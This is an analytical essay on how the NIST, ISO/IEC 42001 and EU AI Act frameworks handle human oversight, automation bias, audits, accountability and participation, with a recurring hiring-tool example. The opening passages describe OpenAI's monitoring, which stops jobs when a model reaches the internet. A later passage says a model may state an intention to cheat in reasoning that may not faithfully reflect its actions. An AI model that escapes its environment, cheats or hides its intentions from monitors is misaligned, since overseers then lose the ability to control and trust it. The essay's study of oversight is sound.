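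OpenAI now stops a job automatically when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. Usually a person must act to prevent harm, but here people only have to decide whether to restart the job, and they can take their time. This uses their limited attention well, because stopping a job by mistake wastes some computing time, while letting one continue by mistake may do irreversible damage. A person still has to judge alerts about behaviour that is harder to classify.

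OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release to the public. Before a model moves to the next stage, a safety review assesses both the model and its safeguards. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model. The review before staff use matters because that stage gives the model access to the internet, internal messages and the company's source code.

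These reviews partly adopt Green's idea that an organisation should have to show that its safeguards work before it uses a system. However, Green wanted the public to examine the evidence and approve the system, whereas OpenAI examines its own evidence. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, but describes full **safety cases** (comprehensive, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough) as "aspirational".

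Competition could weaken all of this. In The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, Andrew Freedman of the safety group Fathom says OpenAI's effort appears genuine, but he expects that whether it lasts will depend on market pressure and how hard alignment is to verify. A company that can drop an expensive safeguard without anyone's approval may do so when a rival releases a better model.

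### The promise of outside auditors

Outside auditors could make such a decision harder to hide. OpenAI has already let outsiders examine one failure, the incident that led to its August changes. The security company CrowdStrike helped investigate it, and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research issued their own reports, according to 日本時事新聞. But these were reviews of a single incident after it happened, not regular audits of the company's safeguards.

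New York's bias audits showed what can go wrong when the audited company supplies the data and nobody has to act on a bad result. The value of regular audits would depend on whether auditors could see unreleased models and incident records and publish their findings, and on who could penalise a company that failed.

Outsiders would also need to know what the auditors were checking before they could tell what a good result means. CBS News reported that in August the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, but had not released it by 10 September.

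### Users' trust and the people affected

METR's nine common elements do not include calibrated trust or appeal, though METR notes that each company's policy is different. OpenAI publishes test results for its most advanced models in system cards and has outsiders test the most capable ones before release. This gives people evidence on which to base warranted trust, but it does not show whether users rely on a model more when it is right than when it is wrong, which would require tests with users.

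Trust also matters among a developer's own staff. OpenAI checks how easy each model is to monitor, and rates a model as easier to monitor if it states an intention to cheat in its written reasoning. IMDA warns that this reasoning may not faithfully explain what an agent does. Staff who find nothing suspicious in it could therefore trust the model too much. A developer could measure this by planting known bad behaviour in the records and counting how much of it staff catch.

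These documents lack an appeal process partly because of their purpose. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers catastrophic and systemic risks, which don't include one applicant losing an interview. Employment and data protection law are better suited to protecting that applicant's rights. But frontier developers also make decisions about individuals. OpenAI uses agents and human reviewers to look for customers who misuse its models, and a security researcher whom they wrongly flag would have good reason to want an appeal.

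OpenAI accepts incident reports from users, as Blockport notes. Any employee can also propose that the company publish an incident, and if staff disagree, the Safety Advisory Group decides. An organisation whose systems a model has entered may therefore learn what happened, but the company that caused the harm decides whether to publish.

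## Which concepts the frameworks took up, changed or left out

NIST, ISO/IEC and the EU all want people to oversee AI systems, but a document that satisfies one of them may fall far short of what another demands. It therefore matters both whether each of them mentions an idea from human-centred AI and how firmly it adopts that idea.

### Four degrees of incorporation

A framework can incorporate a concept to four degrees. Take automation bias among the recruiters who use the hiring tool:

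- **Named as an aim:** the document mentions the concept, as a goal or a danger, but recommends no action. It might warn that recruiters can defer to a ranking.
- **Given as guidance:** the document recommends an action, such as training recruiters, but an organisation can skip it and still conform.
- **Required:** the organisation must train its recruiters.
- **Required with a test:** the organisation must train its recruiters and measure whether they then catch wrong rankings.

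The table shows how far the frameworks took up each concept and which clause supports each entry. NIST's framework is voluntary, so nothing in it can count as more than guidance. "Draft" means the draft European standard on human oversight, which may still change.

| Concept | NIST | ISO/IEC 42001 | EU AI Act and its standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Appropriate reliance** | Named (Generative AI Profile) | Left out | Left out (Article 14 covers only over-reliance) |
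| **Automation bias** | Named (Generative AI Profile) | Named (Annex C, as "technology complacency") | Required, as awareness (Article 14(4)); draft heading on testing |
| **Overseer's powers** | Guidance (Manage 2.4) | Guidance (Annex B, on A.9.2 and A.9.3) | Required (Articles 14(4) and 26(2)) |
| **Overseer's working conditions** | Guidance on resources in general (Playbook, Govern 2.3) | Required, as resources in general (clause 7.1) | Required, as "necessary support" (Article 26(2)); draft heading on overload |
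| **Assigned responsibility** | Guidance (Govern 2.1) | Required (clause 5.3) | Required (Articles 17 and 26(2)) |
| **Logging** | Guidance on monitoring, not on logs (Measure 2.4) | Required if the organisation selects the control (A.6.2.8) | Required (Articles 12 and 26(6)) |
| **Appeal** | Guidance (Measure 3.3) | Left out (A.8.3 covers only reports of harm) | Left out (Article 86 requires only an explanation) |
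| **Participation of affected people** | Guidance (Govern 5.1, Measure 1.3) | Named (Annex B cites ISO 9241-210) | Guidance (draft of EN 18286, Annex A) |
| **Loss of skill** | Left out | Left out | Left out |
| **Well-being** | Guidance, as impacts to document (Map 1.1) | Required, as an assessment of impacts (clause 6.1.4) | Named (recital 6) |

No entry clearly qualifies as "required with a test". The draft heading on testing for automation bias could qualify if the final standard makes the test compulsory. ISO/IEC 42001 requires organisations to check whether their controls work, but lets them decide what counts as working.

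The frameworks set stricter tests for AI systems than for the people who oversee them. Under Measure 2.5 of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, an organisation demonstrates that its system is valid and reliable. The draft European standard on risk management has a chapter on testing. In hiring, a provider may therefore have to produce more evidence about a system's ranking of candidates than anyone has to produce about the recruiters who check it.

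The frameworks have most fully adopted the concepts that leave a record. An auditor can read a list of responsibilities, open a log or press an override button, but would have to measure people's behaviour to assess reliance or skill. Two draft European standards, CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* and *prEN 18229-1*, deal largely with logging. Logging is also less optional under ISO/IEC 42001 than it appears in the table. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, most of the standard's controls apply to most organisations in practice.

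A self-assessment checklist from EDPS (2026) comes closer to testing people. It covers training on automation bias and exercises that use a system's known failures. But an organisation could tick both boxes after holding the training and exercises, even if its staff missed most of the failures.

### What two mapping studies found

In *Toward Human-Centered Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, Tahaei, Constantinides and Quercia (2023) compared academic research with NIST's framework. They sorted 164 papers from four conferences on human-computer interaction and AI ethics into six themes, then matched each theme to part of the framework. A paper could belong to several themes.

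| Theme | Papers | Closest part of NIST's framework |
|---|---|---|
| **Governance** | 94 (57%) | The Govern function; "accountable and transparent"; "valid and reliable" |
| **Fairness** | 71 (43%) | "Fair, with harmful bias managed" |
| **Explainability** | 41 (25%) | "Explainable and interpretable" |
| **Human flourishing** | 23 (14%) | "Safe", but only loosely |
| **Privacy** | 19 (12%) | "Privacy-enhanced" |
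| **Security** | 10 (6%) | "Secure and resilient" |

Five of the six themes have a close counterpart in NIST's framework, so researchers and NIST seem to worry about mostly the same subjects. NIST also covers environmental impact, in Measure 2.12, whereas none of the papers discussed AI's effects on natural resources.

The counts measure how much researchers published on each theme, not how far NIST adopted their findings. They also depend on the choice of conferences, since security researchers often publish elsewhere. More importantly, trust, reliance and oversight have no theme of their own. Tahaei and colleagues discuss automation bias and algorithm aversion under fairness, a theme that has a close match in the framework. A mapping by theme therefore cannot show that NIST's subcategories leave out reliance.

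Dhiman compares NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Act. All three cover a system's whole life cycle, organise the work around risk management, rely on documentation, include human oversight and accountability, and address suppliers. They differ in legal force, in their concept of risk and in what they govern. The Act governs systems and the companies responsible for them, NIST's framework governs a process, and ISO/IEC 42001 governs an organisation.

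For example, the hiring tool is high-risk in EU law because of its purpose, even if an employer using NIST's method finds little residual risk. Dhiman advises organisations to record both the legal classification and the residual risk, so that a finding of low risk never overrides a legal duty. Dhiman also calls it a "category error" to treat a voluntary certificate as evidence of legal compliance.

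A mapping can easily overstate agreement. Dhiman's table, for example, matches Article 14 of the Act with "Annex A oversight controls" in ISO/IEC 42001, although the standard mentions human oversight only in its guidance. An employer that relied on this match might think it had met a legal duty when it had only considered a recommendation. Dhiman says the documents share eight areas, but none of these is about participation, loss of skill or well-being.

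### Trust became a property of systems

Lee and See described trust as an attitude. A standard can hardly require recruiters to hold an attitude, and a provider cannot fully control whether they do, so the frameworks regulate the AI system's properties that would justify trust.

*Legal Provocations for HCI* (Urquhart, McGarry and Crabtree, 2022) describes how the 2021 proposal for the AI Act changed the Expert Group's idea of trustworthiness, which had combined several values that could conflict. The proposal treated trustworthiness as fundamentally a matter of managing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and it defined in law what providers had to do. This provided legal certainty because companies could no longer choose their own definition. Urquhart and colleagues expected this to affect "ethics washing", in which companies adopt ethical principles to avoid regulation but do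 little about actual harms.

CEN made a similar change when it defined quality as compliance with the Act. In ISO 9001, quality includes customers' expectations, but an authority can check compliance more easily than it can decide whose expectations matter.

According to *The European Commitment to Human-Centered Technology* (Calero Valdez, Heine and colleagues, 2024), the Act's vocabulary shows the same preference by favouring "transparency" over "explainability". Whether a system is explainable depends on whether its users understand the explanation, while transparency sounds more like a physical property that engineers could measure without asking anyone.

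The frameworks left out the idea that a person's trust in a system should match its abilities. If the provider puts a green tick beside the tool's top-ranked applicants, for example, recruiters may stop reading the other applications, although the ranking is just as accurate as before. A test of the ranking alone would not detect this change in recruiters' behaviour.

*Towards a Human-Centric AI Trustworthiness Risk Management Framework* proposes bringing users back into risk management by assessing them in every cycle. It warns against over-trust, but its main objective is to build trustworthy systems that users trust. Appropriate reliance would be a better objective.

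### Oversight became a risk control

The Expert Group wanted oversight partly to protect people's autonomy, but in the newer documents it is mainly a way to reduce harm. The draft European standard on oversight has a section on integrating oversight with risk management, and the draft standard on risk management ranks controls in a hierarchy.

This approach has practical advantages. Makers of machinery and medical devices already manage risk this way, and the approach lets a provider compare oversight with alternatives such as correcting the model.

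If human oversight is only a risk control, an employer can remove it once a hiring tool makes fewer mistakes than the recruiters do. An applicant might still want a person to consider their career, and a recruiter might still want to exercise judgement, but a calculation of probability and severity gives little weight to either wish.

Treating human oversight as a risk control gives regulators a stronger reason to demand evidence that it works. CEN-CENELEC's draft on risk management covers monitoring whether controls work. If recruiters are a control, an authority can reasonably ask how many bad rankings they catch. That question would be harder to justify if oversight were meant only to show respect for applicants.

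### Accountability became documentation

Bovens defines accountability as an actor having to answer to a forum that can judge it. The AI Act requires providers to have an "accountability framework". Adam Leon Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, summarises this as defining the responsibilities of management and staff. Such a framework identifies the actors but does not create a forum to question them.

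Auditors have good reasons to prefer documents. Dhiman notes that ISO/IEC 42001 certificates typically last three years, with an audit every year. An auditor who visits for a few days needs records of what happened during the rest of the year. Records also remain available after staff leave, and a court can use them long after a decision.

SureCloud, which sells compliance software, lists the evidence an auditor might expect, including test reports, approvals, event logs, plans for reversing a deployment and impact assessments that name the affected groups. It says companies commonly have approvals on paper that their software does not enforce, and never practise applying their criteria for reversing a deployment. An employer could likewise have a well-written plan for switching off the hiring tool but never have tried processing a day's applications by hand.

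With the shift to documentation, an employer may have a file proving that it assessed the risk to applicants, but applicants cannot challenge the file or use it to get a new decision.

Documentation could still support real accountability if it recorded results as well as procedures. CEN-CENELEC's definition of "objective evidence" covers observations, measurements and tests, so a record that recruiters caught 46 of 92 planted errors would qualify.

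### Participation without a vote

The frameworks mostly provide for consultation, which means asking people for their views, rather than participation in the stronger sense of giving them a share in the decision. Even the consultation is usually optional.

NIST's Playbook suggests working with community groups to set the limits of acceptable use. Under Measure 1.3, organisations consult affected communities "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance". An employer that tolerates more risk may therefore consult less, even though job applicants bear much of that risk.

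CEN-CENELEC's draft describes consultation as useful for deciding how much risk is acceptable. The hiring tool's provider could ask applicants whether ranking 90 good candidates too low each month is tolerable. Since nobody knows in advance who will apply, it could instead ask a campaign group. The draft allows for such representatives, but it says that people's perceptions of harm to their rights are "not considered determinative".

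The draft's reason is that a system can violate people's rights without their knowledge, as covert surveillance does. This is a good reason not to treat silence as consent, especially from applicants who never see their ranking, but a weaker one for letting a provider overrule applicants who understand the system and object to it.

Participation in practice goes little beyond what the rules call for. Responsible Ai UK's *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that meaningful co-production with users and experts remains the exception, particularly for large general-purpose models. Tahaei and colleagues say it is unclear whether participatory design, in which affected people help make design decisions, can work for complex algorithmic systems.

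Affected people also have little influence over the standards. The European Ombudsman opened its inquiry into AI standards after a complaint. The demands at issue included publishing the committees' minutes and working documents, and representing societal interests in a more balanced way.

### Skills and well-being

Gradual loss of skill is the clearest omission. Parasuraman and colleagues included it among the effects that designers should consider first, but none of the main documents deals with it, although they cover competence.

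One likely reason is that skill declines slowly, without causing an incident to report. The employer may notice the decline only when it switches the tool off. It could find out sooner by having recruiters judge a different set of 100 past applications every six months without a ranking. If a recruiter recognised 80% of the good applicants in the first test and 65% a year later, the employer could schedule more unaided work. Measure 4.3 of NIST's framework covers improvements and declines in performance, and an employer could apply it to people as well as software.

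Tahaei and colleagues found only a loose match between **well-being** and NIST's "safe" characteristic, because they include meaning, purpose and close relationships in human flourishing, whereas "safe" is about not endangering life, health, property or the environment. Well-being was one of the Expert Group's seven requirements, but in the AI Act it is only an aim in a recital, which creates no duty of its own.

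Requirements for well-being are hard to write because people need different things. A simple measure can also mislead, as when a company treats time spent on its product as a sign that users are doing well.

Rules about working conditions would be easier to write and check. Tahaei and colleagues cite research on content moderators and on workers who label training data, which led to recommendations for honest job descriptions, daily or weekly limits on how much material people review, and mental health benefits. They also cite a study of safety drivers in self-driving cars, who bore risks passed down from the rest of the industry and had little chance of advancing. A limit on how many applications a recruiter reviews each day could protect both the recruiter and the applicants.

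### Researchers' criticisms and the replies

Calero Valdez and colleagues argue that the AI Act uses central terms without a sound theory of how people interact with AI. For example, providers must give information about a system's accuracy, but the Act does not specify how detailed that information should be. Developers who face large fines want clearer duties. Calero Valdez and colleagues warn that without better ways to assess AI systems, the Act could repeat the confused implementation of the GDPR.

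Calero Valdez and colleagues acknowledge that the Act is deliberately abstract so that it can cover many kinds of AI, adapt to new ones and avoid loopholes. Technical standards are meant to supply the detail, as the Joint Research Centre explains, but they are late.

Standard-setters can also point out that researchers have not agreed on what to standardise. In *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025), Zhao, who works at China's national standards institute, and Xu list the lack of a universal framework and the complexity of human-AI interaction among the obstacles to standardisation. They note that an AI system may adapt as people use it and make unpredictable errors, whereas a conventional program follows fixed rules. A standard that prescribed one screen design could soon be out of date.

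This reply is convincing when researchers ask for a particular design, such as a certain type of explanation, because the evidence on such designs is mixed. It is much less convincing as an objection to testing, because an employer can plant 92 known errors and count how many its recruiters catch without a complete theory of trust.

Cost is a better objection. Responsible Ai UK finds that audits are expensive and require expertise that smaller organisations often lack. It is also concerned that assessments will become "box-ticking" exercises. Requiring every small employer to run its own experiment would add to the expense and the need for expertise, while accepting a checklist would make box-ticking more likely. For standard products, a sensible compromise would be for the provider to run a shared test and for each employer to then run a smaller check under its own workload.

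### Does adopting a framework change practice?

The best evidence on adoption is about companies' own ethics policies, not the NIST, ISO/IEC or EU documents. Tahaei and colleagues cite a study of AI startups, which found that those that had experience of privacy regulation, or had data-sharing partnerships with large technology firms, were more likely to adopt ethical principles. They were also more willing to take costly steps to follow their policies, such as deleting training data or turning down business.

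So some companies do act on their principles at their own expense, but the study does not show that their policies caused this. A startup that had already dealt with privacy law might have deleted the data anyway.

Guidelines can also influence everyday work. Tahaei and colleagues describe research showing that practitioners used Google's *People + AI Guidebook* to solve design problems, train colleagues, communicate between teams and develop internal resources. This does not show that the resulting products were better for people. Tahaei and colleagues also say it is unknown whether open-source AI communities adopt such guidelines.

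There is less evidence for the main frameworks:

- **NIST:** NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* has a short chapter on the framework's effectiveness, but NIST could not report results from organisations using the final version before it existed.
- **ISO/IEC 42001:** the evidence on adoption is still thin, as *LAAF* notes.
- **EU AI Act:** nobody can yet measure the effect of complying with the duties for recruitment tools, because those duties do not apply yet.
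- **A combined approach:** Dhiman proposes using one set of controls for all three documents, but has not tested this in field studies or experiments.

Companies may also adopt a framework for reasons unrelated to safety. According to Dhiman, Colorado's original AI law, repealed and replaced in 2026, recognised both NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for a legal defence. Such a rule encourages adoption, but companies that mainly want legal protection may change their documentation more than the way they work.

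Researchers could test whether certification improves oversight by comparing certified and uncertified employers over time. For example, recruiters at one employer might catch 50% of planted errors before certification and 60% afterwards. At a similar employer without a certificate, the figure might rise from 50% to 58% over the same period, perhaps because both use a new version of the tool. If the two employers would otherwise have improved by the same amount, certification would account for about 2 percentage points of the improvement. Researchers who looked only at the certified employer would attribute all 10 points to certification.
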